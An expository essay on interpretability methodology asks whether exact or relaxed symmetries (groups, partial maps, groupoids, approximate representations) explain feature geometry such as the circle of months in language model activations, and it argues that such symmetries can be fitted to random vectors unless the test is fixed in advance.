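# Testing whether an approximate or partial symmetry explains the geometry of learned features

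## How a symmetry is used to explain the shape of features, and how it is relaxed

A neural network trained on text turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors for related words often form regular arrangements. The months of the year are the standard example. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, the sentence "The month of the year is" followed by each month in turn. They recorded the activations, the vectors that the network computes as it processes the sentence, and looked for the directions along which the twelve vectors differ most. The months form a circle in calendar order along the top two directions. The same circle appears in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, a much simpler model in which every word has one fixed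 vector. Historical years follow an open, rippled curve, and stars and constellations lie on a sphere.

One explanation for these shapes is symmetry. In ordinary text, January relates to March in much the same way as June relates to August, and group theory describes this kind of symmetry. To explain a shape by symmetry, a researcher names a group, states how it rearranges the concepts, and derives the shape from that. Real concepts rarely have an exact symmetry, so the researcher may have to relax it, and it is then unclear whether the relaxed symmetry still explains the shape.

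### The vocabulary, on the twelve months

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. It has an identity element, which leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The group for the months is the cyclic group of order twelve, which consists of the numbers 0 to 11 added as on a clock face, so that 7 + 8 = 3. Its identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7.

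A group action is a rule by which each element of a group moves the concepts around, consistently with the group's multiplication. Here the element 3 moves every month three places forward, so January goes to April and November to February, and moving by 3 and then by 4 is the same as moving by 7. For any two months, exactly one element moves the first to the second. The months can therefore be given a labelling, which assigns each concept to a group element, with January as 0, February as 1 and so on. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove that the predicted embeddings don't depend on which month the labelling starts from. The order of the months does matter, because a shuffled labelling describes a different action.

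A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For the cycle of twelve months, rotating the plane by 30 or 60 degrees per month gives a representation, because twelve steps make a whole number of turns. Rotating by 31 degrees per month does not, because twelve steps overshoot a full turn by 12 degrees. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. For a cyclic group, the irreducible representations are the sine and cosine waves, and here the wave with number k rotates by 30k degrees per month. In real coordinates, the waves for k = 1 to 5 each occupy a plane, while the constant wave (k = 0) and the alternating wave (k = 6) each occupy a line, for a total of twelve dimensions.

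The Gram matrix contains the inner products between all pairs of concept vectors, which determine the vectors' shape up to rotation and reflection. It is invariant under a group G if applying the same group element to both concepts in a pair leaves their inner product unchanged. For the months under cyclic shifts, the entry for January and March must equal the entry for June and August. A symmetric matrix for twelve concepts has 78 distinct entries, but invariance under the cyclic group leaves only seven free, one for each gap from zero to six months. The Gram matrix is invariant exactly when every shift of the months corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the vectors, and these rotations and reflections form a representation of the group.

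### From a table of word counts to a circle

The derivation begins with text. Let P(x) be the frequency of word x, and P(x, y) the frequency with which x and y occur near each other. Both groups of researchers work with the normalised table

M(x, y) = [P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)] / ½[P(x, y) + P(x)P(y)].

An entry of M is zero when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and it always lies between −2 and 2. If they appear together three times as often as chance would predict, the entry is 1, close to the logarithm of 3. In general, an entry is close to the logarithm of the ratio of actual to chance frequency, unless that ratio is extreme.

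Karkada and other co-authors had shown in 2025 that training word2vec, a widely used word-embedding algorithm, is approximately the same as finding vectors whose inner products match the table M as closely as possible. The solution consists of the eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales when it multiplies the list, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Given enough dimensions, and leaving aside negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the embeddings reproduces M.

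Symmetry enters only now. If M is invariant under the cyclic group, its entries depend on the gap between two months alone, so M(m, n) = C(n − m) for some function C. Take the wave w(n) = exp(2πikn/12) and multiply it by the table. Writing n = m + d gives

Σ C(n − m) w(n) = [Σ C(d) exp(2πikd/12)] · w(m),

with the first sum over n and the second over d. The bracket does not depend on m, so the table has only rescaled the wave, and the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is c(k) = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), the sine terms having cancelled because a gap of d months forwards counts the same as d months backwards. The cosine and sine versions of the wave share this eigenvalue and so form a plane. In that plane month m sits, up to a constant factor, at

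√c(k) · (cos 30km°, sin 30km°).

This is a circle on which each month is 30k degrees past the previous one. Subtracting the average vector removes only the constant wave.

The cyclic group determines which circles are possible but not their sizes. The once-a-year circle (k = 1) is larger than the others because of C. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. If σ is the range of that decay, with the year scaled to length 2, the amplitude of wave n is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)) in the limit of many points, so slower waves have larger amplitudes. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a plain circle, and a third dimension adds part of the twice-a-year wave, which bends the circle into a saddle. The ordering of the waves thus depends on smoothness, which models without any group can also have.

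Storan and colleagues extend the argument to any finite group. They prove that if M is invariant and, for any two words, exactly one group element carries the first to the second, then every coordinate of the embeddings is, up to rotation, an entry of an irreducible representation's matrix multiplied by a factor that depends on the corpus. The proof repeats the calculation above with matrices in place of waves, and it works because a representation maps products of group elements to products of matrices. An irreducible representation by matrices of size d contributes eigenvalues that each occur at least d times, so its coordinates come in blocks. Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, with transpositions and inversions acting as a group of 24 elements. For this group's two-dimensional representations, the theorem predicts two interleaved circles of equal radius, one for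 the major chords and one for the minor.

Stars need another version of the derivation, because many different rotations carry one star to another, and a rotation about the axis through a star leaves it in place. The labels are therefore points on a sphere instead of group elements. If M depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. They come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on, and the block of three is the ordinary position on the sphere. The derivation assumes that the objects are spread evenly over the sky. Real stars are not, so Storan and colleagues correct for crowded regions by weighting.

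Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two years, like that of two months, depends only on the time between them. But a list of years has two ends. Shifting the list 1700 to 2020 by ten years does not map it onto itself, so no cyclic group acts on it, and the calculation with waves fails near the ends. They derive the open curve separately, using the form of C instead of a group. The proof relies on special properties of the exponential function. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are not whole numbers.

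### What the theorems assume

All of these results require word statistics to be invariant, "at least approximately". Storan and colleagues call this a strong requirement that many families of words will not meet. Even the chosen examples are not perfectly invariant. In the Wikipedia extract that Storan and colleagues used, "may" occurs about six times as often as any other month name, mostly as a verb, and they had to filter out those uses. Among the years, Karkada and colleagues trace kinks in the curve to the two world wars, which fill so many articles that word statistics are no longer similar from one period to another. Another irregularity comes from Gemma 2 2B, which processes numbers digit by digit and so has similar activations for years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835.

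The theorems are also about word embeddings. There is a known way to derive word embeddings from co-occurrence counts, but no known way to derive a large language model's vectors from them, so both papers extend the result to language models based on observed agreement. For the star activations, Storan and colleagues replace the co-occurrence table with the Gram matrix of the activations and check whether that matrix depends only on angle. This is a reasonable test for a symmetric shape, but it changes the claim. If the Gram matrix is invariant, harmonics follow by algebra, but their origin in the training text still needs separate evidence.

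Even for word embeddings, the link to the text is less direct than the derivation suggests. Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to their chance level, erasing the twelve-by-twelve table that was supposed to produce the circle. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order (with "May" left out of the analysis). They attribute this to the many other seasonal words, such as "ski", which often appears with "December", and "beach", which often appears with "August". In their model, the time of year is a hidden variable that influences all these words. The invariance follows from this variable, without a separate assumption, provided the seasonal words are spread evenly over the year.

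### Four relaxations

A relaxed symmetry is any weakening of an exact group action. Four kinds matter here, and each answers a real need.

In an **approximate representation**, the matrices multiply almost, but not exactly, as the group elements do. The defect is the largest distance between the matrix assigned to a product of two group elements and the product of their matrices. It is zero for an exact representation. With the earlier step of 31 degrees, month m is assigned a rotation by 31m degrees. Products that stay within the year are exact, and products that pass December are off by 12 degrees. If distance means the largest displacement of any unit vector, the defect is 2 sin 6°, or about 0.21. Some tolerance of this kind is unavoidable because the counts are noisy and some words have two meanings.

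An approximate representation with a small enough defect is an exact one plus a small error. *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups* (Gowers and Hatami, 2015) states a theorem of Kazhdan that covers all finite groups. If matrices that preserve length have a defect of at most ε, with ε below 1/200, then an exact representation of the same dimension lies within 2ε of them. *On Ulam stability* (2010) includes a short proof of a slightly more general version. The threshold is strict enough to exclude the example of the months, where the twelve steps would have to miss the full turn by less than 0.3 degrees and 31-degree steps miss it by 12. An exact representation, with 30-degree steps, is still nearby in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

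The choice of distance also matters. Gowers and Hatami average distance over all directions, so a large error in one direction has little effect. They take a group whose smallest non-trivial irreducible representation has dimension n + 1, where n is large, and delete one coordinate from that representation. As n grows, the average defect of the result tends to zero, but no exact representation of dimension n is close to it, although one of slightly different dimension always is. Cyclic groups don't have this problem, because all their irreducible representations over the complex numbers are one-dimensional. For other groups, if a researcher has first reduced the activations to a few leading directions, a small average error may not mean that an exact representation of the same dimension is close.

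A **partial symmetry** is a move that applies to only some of the concepts. On the numbers one to ten, "add three" takes one to four and seven to ten, but is undefined at eight, nine and ten. It is reversible where it applies, so it is a one-to-one map between two parts of the list. *Primer on Inverse Semigroups I* (Lawson, 2020) presents the algebra of such maps, the inverse semigroup. This is a set with an associative operation in which every element s has exactly one partner t satisfying sts = s and tst = t. The partner of "add three" is "subtract three". Adding three and then subtracting three returns one to seven to their places but is undefined on the other numbers, so the result is only part of the identity. Lawson shows that an inverse semigroup is a group exactly when it has a single element that equals its own square. Here both the full identity and the identity on one to seven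 equal their own squares, so the maps do not form a group. Repeating a partial move can shrink its domain further. "Add three" applies to seven of the ten numbers when used once, four when used twice, and one when used three times.

Shift symmetry has to be relaxed to partial shifts for any sequence with an end, such as a range of numbers or the list of years. This can keep most of the constraint. A symmetric table for ten numbers has 55 distinct entries. Invariance would leave six of them free if the numbers wrapped around like months, and it leaves ten free with partial shifts, one for each gap from zero to nine. So much of the constraint survives because every partial shift is part of the same shift of the whole number line. Partial maps chosen one at a time to fit the data would not guarantee this.

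A **groupoid** consists of reversible moves, called arrows, each with a starting point and an end point. Two arrows combine only when one ends where the other starts. This structure suits families whose members play different roles. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) uses groupoids for images with a boundary, where a pixel in a corner has different surroundings from one in the middle. On a rectangle, it keeps only the arrows that respect the local shape of the boundary, so the interior, the edges and the corners become separate classes. The numbers one to ten give a smaller example. One and ten have a single neighbour each and the rest have two, so arrows can join one with ten, and other arrows can join the numbers from two to nine with each other. The arrow from two to five combines with the arrow from five to nine, but not with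 the arrow from one to ten.

A groupoid alone constrains very little, because each arrow moves a single concept and each entry of the Gram matrix involves two. Ibort and colleagues face the same problem with network layers that mix the values at many points. They solve it by also specifying which collections of arrows move a whole region together. Two researchers who agree on the groupoid may still disagree about those collections, and so about what the symmetry predicts.

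**Semigroup action.** A semigroup is a set with an associative operation. It need not have an identity or inverses (Wallis, 2013, *Semigroup and Category-Theoretic Approaches to Partial Symmetry*), so its moves can merge concepts. For example, if "add one" acts on the numbers one to ten and leaves ten unchanged, nine and ten both go to ten, and no later move can separate them. Counters that stop at a maximum behave this way, as does replacing "spaniel" or "terrier" with "dog".

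Under this relaxation, the Gram matrix cannot be invariant if the vectors are distinct. If it were invariant under "add one", which sends nine to ten and leaves ten fixed, the entries for nine with nine, nine with ten and ten with ten would all be equal, and the vectors for nine and ten would coincide. A semigroup explanation of distinct points therefore has to require a weaker condition, for instance that some matrix, invertible or not, carries the vector of each number to the vector of the number it moves to.

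The four kinds overlap. Every inverse semigroup is a semigroup, and Ibort and colleagues regard groupoids and inverse semigroups as closely related languages for partial symmetry. The choice between them is often a matter of convenience, but the four kinds differ in how much freedom they allow. Twelve concepts have 479,001,600 one-to-one rearrangements. If a move may leave some concepts out, there are about 53 billion possible moves. If no concept may be left out but several may merge, there are about 8.9 trillion.

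### The cost of relaxing

Exact invariance of the months' table under the cyclic group imposes 71 equations on 78 numbers. Almost any table would violate them badly, so a table that nearly satisfies them is good evidence for the symmetry. Giving up the wrap-around from December to January leaves 66 equations. Restricting the symmetry to a single partial move, from January to February, leaves only the equation that the two vectors have the same length. Tolerating a defect keeps all the equations but allows a larger error in each. Each of these changes can be justified by some real feature of months, years or numbers, but each also allows more tables to pass. With enough relaxation, a symmetry can be fitted to any set of points, and a good fit is then no evidence that the network has learned it.

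## Why a relaxed symmetry can be fitted to any set of points

Suppose we draw twelve random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language model activations, and name them after the months. The vectors have no structure, yet a cyclic group acts on them exactly, and so does a semigroup. If they have equal length, a groupoid and an inverse semigroup of partial maps also fit, even when every map must preserve inner products. The proofs need only elementary linear algebra, and they show which further conditions make a proposed symmetry falsifiable.

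### Exact group actions on random vectors

Vectors are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them equals zero only when every weight is zero. Twelve random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are independent with probability one. Because they are independent, for any twelve targets exactly one linear map on the span of the vectors (the set of all their weighted sums) sends each vector to its target. So every permutation π of the months gives a linear map T(π) that sends the vector v(i) of month i to v(π(i)). T(π) can be extended to an invertible 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by having it leave every direction perpendicular to the span unchanged.

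Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Applying T(σ) and then T(π) sends v(i) to v(σ(i)) and then to v(π(σ(i))), and the matrix of the combined permutation does the same. Linear maps that agree on twelve independent vectors agree on their whole span, so the matrices form an exact representation of the group of all 479,001,600 permutations and of each of its subgroups.

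By Cayley's theorem, every group with twelve elements lies inside the group of all permutations of the twelve months, because each element permutes its own group by multiplication. There are five such groups, and all five act on the random months with zero error, with exactly one element carrying any given month to any other. This holds however the months are labelled. Across all labellings, the five groups can act on twelve months in 21,621,600 distinct ways, of which 9,979,200 are cyclic. The random vectors fit all of them perfectly, including the cyclic action that follows calendar order.

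The argument weakens when the vectors are dependent, because a permutation then extends to a linear map only if it preserves every relation among them. That is, whenever a weighted sum of the v(i) is zero, the same weights on the v(π(i)) must also give zero. Subtracting the average vector, a routine step, creates a single relation (the vectors now sum to zero), and every permutation preserves it. Projecting onto two directions restricts the permutations much more, since twelve vectors in a plane satisfy ten independent relations. If they form a regular twelve-sided polygon centred on the origin, only its 12 rotations and 12 reflections extend to linear maps. Two of the five groups still fit, the cyclic group and the group that combines six of the rotations with six of the reflections, so even a perfect circle of months does not single out the cyclic group.

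### Semigroups, groupoids and partial maps

Because the months' vectors are linearly independent, there is a linear map T that sends January's vector to February's, February's to March's and so on, and December's to itself. The powers of T form a semigroup, and applying T repeatedly to January's vector produces the other months in order. This would work for any ordering of the months. Independent vectors therefore always meet the natural condition for a semigroup explanation, which is that some matrix carries each concept's vector to the next. In two dimensions, the condition can fail from the fourth vector onwards. If the researcher allows a curved map in place of a matrix, the condition always holds for distinct points, since a polynomial map can send each point in a finite sequence to the next.

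A groupoid needs even less. Take one arrow from each month to each month, 144 in all, and let the arrow from January to March followed by the arrow from March to June equal the arrow from January to June. These arrows satisfy the definition of a groupoid whatever the months' vectors are. They also have an exact representation by rotations whenever the vectors have equal length. Choose for each month i a rotation R(i) that carries January's vector to v(i), and assign R(j)R(i)⁻¹ to the arrow from i to j. The middle factors cancel when two arrows combine:

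R(k)R(j)⁻¹ · R(j)R(i)⁻¹ = R(k)R(i)⁻¹.

This works for dependent vectors too, in any space of two or more dimensions.

Partial maps give the most freedom to fit a symmetry. Lawson compares the Wagner–Preston theorem with Cayley's theorem. Cayley's theorem says that every group can be embedded in a group of permutations, and the Wagner–Preston theorem says that every inverse semigroup can be embedded in the collection of all partial one-to-one maps of some set. To define a partial map on k of seven concepts, such as the weekdays, one chooses k starting points, k end points and a matching between them. Summing over k from 0 to 7 gives 130,922 partial maps, compared with 5,040 permutations. The table also counts the maps that preserve all inner products, first for seven unstructured vectors of equal length (with no two pairs sharing an inner product), then for a regular seven-sided polygon.

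| Weekdays in the map | All partial maps | Preserve inner products, unstructured vectors | Preserve inner products, regular polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 882 | 42 | 294 |
| 3 | 7,350 | 35 | 490 |
| 4 | 29,400 | 35 | 490 |
| 5 | 52,920 | 21 | 294 |
| 6 | 35,280 | 7 | 98 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 130,922 | 191 | 1,730 |

The 191 maps of the unstructured vectors form an inverse semigroup, because reversing or combining maps that preserve inner products gives another such map. The one-point maps can carry any weekday to any other, which makes the semigroup's action transitive. A researcher could therefore report that "an inverse semigroup of partial isometries acts transitively on the weekdays" (an isometry preserves distances), but this would be true of any seven vectors of equal length. The smallest maps that give evidence for the polygon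 are defined on two weekdays and carry them to a different pair. The polygon has 252 of these maps and the unstructured vectors have none.

### Zero defect and generous tolerance

The defect of an approximate representation measures only how closely products of the matrices match products in the group. Assigning the identity matrix to every group element gives zero defect for any group and any data, because no concept moves. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, address the same degenerate case for functions, where a constant function is symmetric under every group action. They exclude it by assuming that the action is faithful, meaning here that every group element except the identity changes at least one function in the class.

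Requiring faithfulness is not enough when testing a symmetry of activations. The vectors for the twelve months leave at least 4,084 of the 4,096 dimensions unused, and a group can rotate those dimensions faithfully while every month's vector stays in place. The defect is still zero, different group elements still have different matrices, and all lengths are preserved. A test therefore also needs to measure the misfit, which is the distance between where a matrix sends a concept's vector and where it should go under the labelling.

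A loose tolerance has a similar effect. The normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which Gowers and Hatami use, is ‖A‖ = √(tr(AA*)/n) for an n × n matrix A, where A* is the conjugate transpose and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is the root-mean-square length to which A takes unit vectors. For two unitary matrices (the complex counterparts of rotations and reflections),

‖U − V‖² = 2 − 2 Re tr(UV*)/n.

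If U and V are random, the last term is close to zero, and the distance is close to √2, about 1.41. The largest possible distance is 2. So if a researcher assigns a random unitary matrix to each group element, the defect is about 1.41, and almost any assignment would pass with a tolerance of 1.5.

Smaller tolerances also call for caution. Averaging a function over a group makes it exactly symmetric, and Tahmasebi and Weber prove that under mild conditions this takes a number of transformed copies proportional to the size of the group, whereas approximate symmetry takes a number that grows only with the logarithm of that size. In their illustration, five random rotations out of a group of 100 already give a nearly symmetric function. They count this in favour of approximate symmetry, since a model can reach it easily. But that also makes observing it weaker evidence that the whole group plays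 any part than exact symmetry would be.

### What a small defect guarantees

In the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm too, a small enough defect puts an exact representation nearby. Gowers and Hatami take a finite group and a map f that assigns a unitary n × n matrix to each element, with ‖f(xy) − f(x)f(y)‖ ≤ ε for all x and y and with ε at most 1/16. They prove that there is an exact representation ρ by unitary m × m matrices, and an n × m matrix V with orthonormal rows or columns, such that

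‖f(x) − Vρ(x)V*‖ < 30ε for every x,

where m lies between (1 − 4ε²)n and n/(1 − 4ε²). Their printed theorem names only Abelian groups, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but the abstract and the supporting steps cover all finite groups. De Chiffre, Ozawa and Thom (2017), in *Operator algebraic approach to inverse and stability theorems for amenable groups*, restate it for all finite groups, with 42ε in place of 30ε.

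At ε = 1/16 the bound is 30/16, or about 1.88, which is larger than 1.41, the distance between random matrices. The theorem applies, but it doesn't guarantee that the exact representation is closer to f than a random assignment would be. The bound falls below 1.41 only when the defect is under 0.047, and below a tenth of 1.41 only when the defect is under 0.0047. With fewer than 63 dimensions m equals n, but with 4,096 the exact representation may need up to 65 more dimensions.

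Gowers and Hatami also quote an older theorem by Grove, Karcher and Ruh, which is much sharper in few dimensions.

| Theorem | Norm | Largest defect allowed | Distance to an exact representation | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan | largest displacement of a unit vector | 0.005 | 2ε | unchanged |
| Grove, Karcher and Ruh | normalised Hilbert–Schmidt | 0.37 for n = 2, 0.008 for n = 4,096 | 1.36ε | unchanged |
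| Gowers and Hatami | normalised Hilbert–Schmidt | 0.0625 | 30ε | may change slightly |

The 31-degree steps that Kazhdan's theorem could not cover have the same defect, 0.21, in the normalised norm. That is also too large for Gowers and Hatami's theorem, but Grove, Karcher and Ruh's theorem applies and guarantees an exact two-dimensional representation within 0.28. The obvious candidate, the representation with 30-degree steps, lies within 0.19. Reducing the activations to a few directions before measuring the defect therefore makes the guarantee far more useful.

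De Chiffre and colleagues also have a result for large defects, which uses the average of the normalised trace of f(x)f(y)\*f(yz)f(xz)\* over all x, y and z. The average is 1 for an exact representation, and if it is at least c, then some exact representation has a correlation of at least c/2 with f. When the group is small, even random matrices give an appreciable average. With twelve elements, the terms in which x = y or z is the identity make up 23 out of every 144, and each equals 1 whatever the matrices are. Random matrices therefore reach c ≈ 0.16, so they have a correlation of at least 0.08 with some exact representation despite having no symmetry.

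For an infinite group, matrices that almost satisfy the group's relations can be far from any that satisfy them exactly. One such relation is that two moves commute, as a step to the next month and a step to the next year should. *Quantitative Tsirelson's Theorems via Approximate Schur's Lemma and Probabilistic Stampfli's Theorems* (2025) describes Dan Voiculescu's 1983 counterexample, which uses two matrices. The "shift" matrix moves each of n coordinates one place along, with wrap-around, and the "clock" matrix multiplies coordinate k by exp(2πik/n). Swapping their order changes the product only by the factor exp(2πi/n), so in 4,096 dimensions the two products are 0.0015 apart. Yet if distance means the largest displacement of any unit vector, no exactly commuting pair of unitary matrices is close to these two, however large n is.

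Whether almost commuting unitary matrices must be near commuting ones depends on the norm used to measure distance. *Almost commuting matrices with respect to normalized Hilbert-Schmidt norm* (Glebsky, 2010) proves that they always are if distance is averaged over directions. For the stricter operator norm, *On almost commuting unitary matrices* (Dor-On, Hall and Kachkovskiy, 2025) gives explicit bounds on the distance to a commuting pair when a known obstruction is absent.

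Voiculescu's example does not contradict Kazhdan's theorem, which also covers groups of commuting moves. The theorem requires a small defect for every product, and here only the product of two single steps has one. Moving b clock steps past a shift steps introduces a factor of exp(2πiab/n). When ab = n/2, this factor is −1 and the defect is 2. A researcher who checks only the basic moves would find a defect of 0.0015. For a finite group, checking every product takes little computation, with 144 products for the months and 576 for the 24 major and minor triads.

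Whether an approximate representation is near an exact one also depends on the group. De Chiffre and colleagues cite a construction by Rolli for the free group on two generators, whose elements are strings of two letters and their inverses, where the only rule is that a letter cancels its inverse. This group has approximate representations by single complex numbers with a defect as small as one likes, all of them a fixed distance away from any exact representation. Ioana, in *Almost commuting matrices and stability for product groups* (2021), shows that for some product groups stability fails even in the averaged norm. Finite groups avoid both problems, but the theorems still guarantee only that some exact representation is near. That representation may be the trivial one, so the misfit must still be tested separately.

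### Requiring moves to preserve inner products

The matrices T(π) that permute the random months stretch some directions and shrink others. Requiring every T(π) to be a rotation or reflection rules out most of the trivial group actions. A rotation or reflection that carries out π exists exactly when π leaves the Gram matrix G unchanged, where G(i, j) is the inner product of v(i) and v(j). Rotations and reflections preserve inner products, so the condition is necessary. Conversely, the squared length of a weighted sum Σ c(i)v(i) is Σ c(i)c(j)G(i, j). If G(i, j) always equals G(π(i), π(j)), replacing each v(i) by v(π(i)) leaves the length of every weighted sum unchanged. Sums that equal zero therefore stay zero, so the replacement gives a well-defined linear map that preserves length.

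Under any group of order twelve, the entry for elements g and h depends only on g⁻¹h, and an element and its inverse share an entry. The number of free entries is therefore (12 + t)/2, where t is the number of elements whose square is the identity. The cyclic group has two such elements, so it leaves 7 of the 78 entries free.

| Group of order twelve | Distinct actions on the months | Free entries in the Gram matrix |
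|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 9,979,200 | 7 |
| Dicyclic | 3,326,400 | 7 |
| Product of cyclic groups of orders 6 and 2 | 3,326,400 | 8 |
| Rotations of a tetrahedron | 1,663,200 | 8 |
| Rotations and reflections of a hexagon | 3,326,400 | 10 |

Each of the 21,621,600 actions now imposes a condition that unstructured vectors violate. A researcher who tries many labellings and reports the best still has much freedom, and a description length can measure that freedom in bits.

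In high dimension, even random points can pass a test for approximate invariance. The inner product of two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. The Gram matrix of the random months is therefore close to the identity matrix, which every permutation preserves. With a tolerance of 0.1 per entry, all 479,001,600 permutations of the months would normally pass as approximate symmetries. The error has to be compared with the spread of the off-diagonal entries, since a fixed tolerance is meaningless without that scale.

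The inner product must also stay fixed, because a researcher who can choose it afterwards can turn any linear action of a finite group into one by rotations and reflections. If the group acts by invertible matrices T(g), the average over all g of the ordinary inner product of T(g)x and T(g)y is a new inner product of x and y, and every matrix in the group preserves it.

Preprocessing can make that choice without anyone noticing. Whitening, a standard step, rescales a set of vectors to have equal variance in every direction they span. If the only linear relation among twelve vectors is that they sum to zero, as is usual after centring in 4,096 dimensions, whitening always turns them into a regular simplex, the eleven-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, in which all pairs are equally far apart. Every permutation of the whitened vectors preserves their Gram matrix, but this symmetry comes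 entirely from the whitening.

### Newman's objection

This problem also arose in philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us little about the physical world beyond its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we learn almost nothing from the claim that some relation with a given structure holds among a set of things. We can take any example of the structure, pair its members one to one with the things, and relate the things in the same way as their counterparts. This works for any set of the right size, so we learn from the claim only how many things there are.

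Labelling the twelve months with the elements of a group is the same construction. A group of order twelve acts on the months simply because there are twelve of them.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He added that he had never meant to claim that only structure is known, since he had assumed that the physical world is continuous in space and time with what people perceive. Later defenders of structural views have often replied similarly that the relations must be specified independently of their structure, for instance as causal or natural relations. This reply works, but it requires accepting that something beyond structure is known.

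Such a relation is available for word embeddings. Karkada et al. and Storan et al. start from co-occurrence counts, and the calendar gives the order of the months. Neither the counts nor the order depends on the shape of the embeddings, so data from a corpus can disprove the claim that the co-occurrence table is invariant under calendar shifts.

Inner products between a language model's activations are harder to justify, because the network computes with products of activations and weights. If every activation x becomes Ax, for an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weight matrix W becomes WA⁻¹, the product Wx stays the same but the Gram matrix of the activations changes. Steps that rescale activations to a standard length limit the choice of A, because they depend on ordinary length. A test that uses activations should therefore state why it uses the ordinary inner product, or show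 that the network's behaviour has the same symmetry.

### A transitive group assumed on a cluster of features

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies toy networks that compress 1,024 input features into between 16 and 512 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature has a vector, and features have to share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. In 3,200 training runs, the networks used almost all of their capacity. The paper proves that if a network uses all of its capacity, its features separate into clusters in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each cluster forms a tight frame. In a tight frame, the squared inner products of the vectors with a unit vector in their subspace add up to the same total for every such unit vector. Known shapes from toy models, such as triangles, pentagons and the square antiprism (two parallel squares,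 one turned by 45 degrees), are all tight frames.

To classify the shapes, the appendix takes a cluster of p features and assumes a transitive group of permutations, meaning one that can carry any feature to any other. Such a group always exists, because the cyclic group of order p acts this way on any p labels, whatever the vectors are. The appendix cites Cayley's theorem, but that theorem concerns how groups embed in permutation groups and has no bearing on feature vectors. The lemmas that follow identify the matrices that such a group leaves unchanged, and they hold for every transitive group of permutations.

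The geometric claim is that the cluster's own Gram matrix is one of those unchanged matrices. A tight frame does not guarantee this. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees form a tight frame. The middle vector has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the others, while the inner product of those two is −0.5. Every permutation that preserves the Gram matrix must therefore leave the middle vector in place, so no transitive group of permutations preserves the matrix.

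The same three vectors are a counterexample to the paper's remark that any tight frame of d + 1 features in d dimensions must be a simplex, which for three vectors in a plane would mean an equilateral triangle. The formal corollary avoids the problem by also requiring the vectors to sum to zero. Training may steer networks away from arrangements like this one, but that would not follow from Cayley's theorem.

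Even a transitive group that preserves the Gram matrix may not determine the shape. The cube and the square antiprism both place eight unit vectors in three dimensions, and each has a transitive group of rotations and reflections. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the number of vectors and the dimension do not distinguish the two shapes, and that only the antiprism appears as a stable arrangement in toy models. Their inner products differ because every corner of the cube has an opposite corner, with inner product −1, while no corner of the antiprism does.

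## Fixing the candidate structure before looking at the fit

All the trivial fits above depend on a choice that the researcher makes after seeing the vectors, such as a labelling, an inner product or a list of partial maps. The simplest remedy is to make the choices first. The researcher writes down seven items, fits the model once and reports the score, whether good or bad. The table shows what this record might look like for the months in a language model. (Such a model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

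| Item | Example for the months | What the researcher could do if the item stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Group or groupoid | Cyclic group of order twelve | Try the other four groups of order twelve, then partial maps, until one fits |
| Labelling | January is 0, February is 1 and so on | Search 9,979,200 cyclic actions for the best |
| Layer | Layer 12, last token of the month's name | Pick the layer with the clearest circle |
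| Subspace | Top four principal components after centring, without whitening | Look for a plane in which the months form a circle |
| Tolerance | Cyclic averages must explain 80% of the variance in the Gram matrix | Set the threshold just below the result |
| Exceptions | "May", because it is also a verb | Drop the months that fit worst |
| Score | Share of variance that the cyclic averages explain | Report whichever measure looks best |

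Every item left open gives the researcher more attempts at finding a fit. If ten structures each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. For a groupoid, the record must also include the collections of arrows that move together.

A researcher can unknowingly choose a subspace that guarantees the expected shape. Suppose each month is assigned one of twelve perpendicular unit vectors. For each of the 19,958,400 circular orders of the months, there is a plane on which the vectors' projections form a perfect circle of radius 0.41 in that order. Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a researcher who uses the month names to look for a plane will find the calendar circle even in random vectors. Principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, avoid this problem because they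 are computed without the names.

Storan and colleagues used the expected answer to help choose the layer for two of their networks. In ChordBERT, a small network trained on chord sequences, they used layer 3 because its leading directions already matched the representation they were looking for. In Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, they used layer 72 of 89, where a linear map best recovers the true positions of the stars. Both choices favour the hypothesis. The scores are high enough that this probably makes little difference, but choosing the layers on other data would have removed the doubt.

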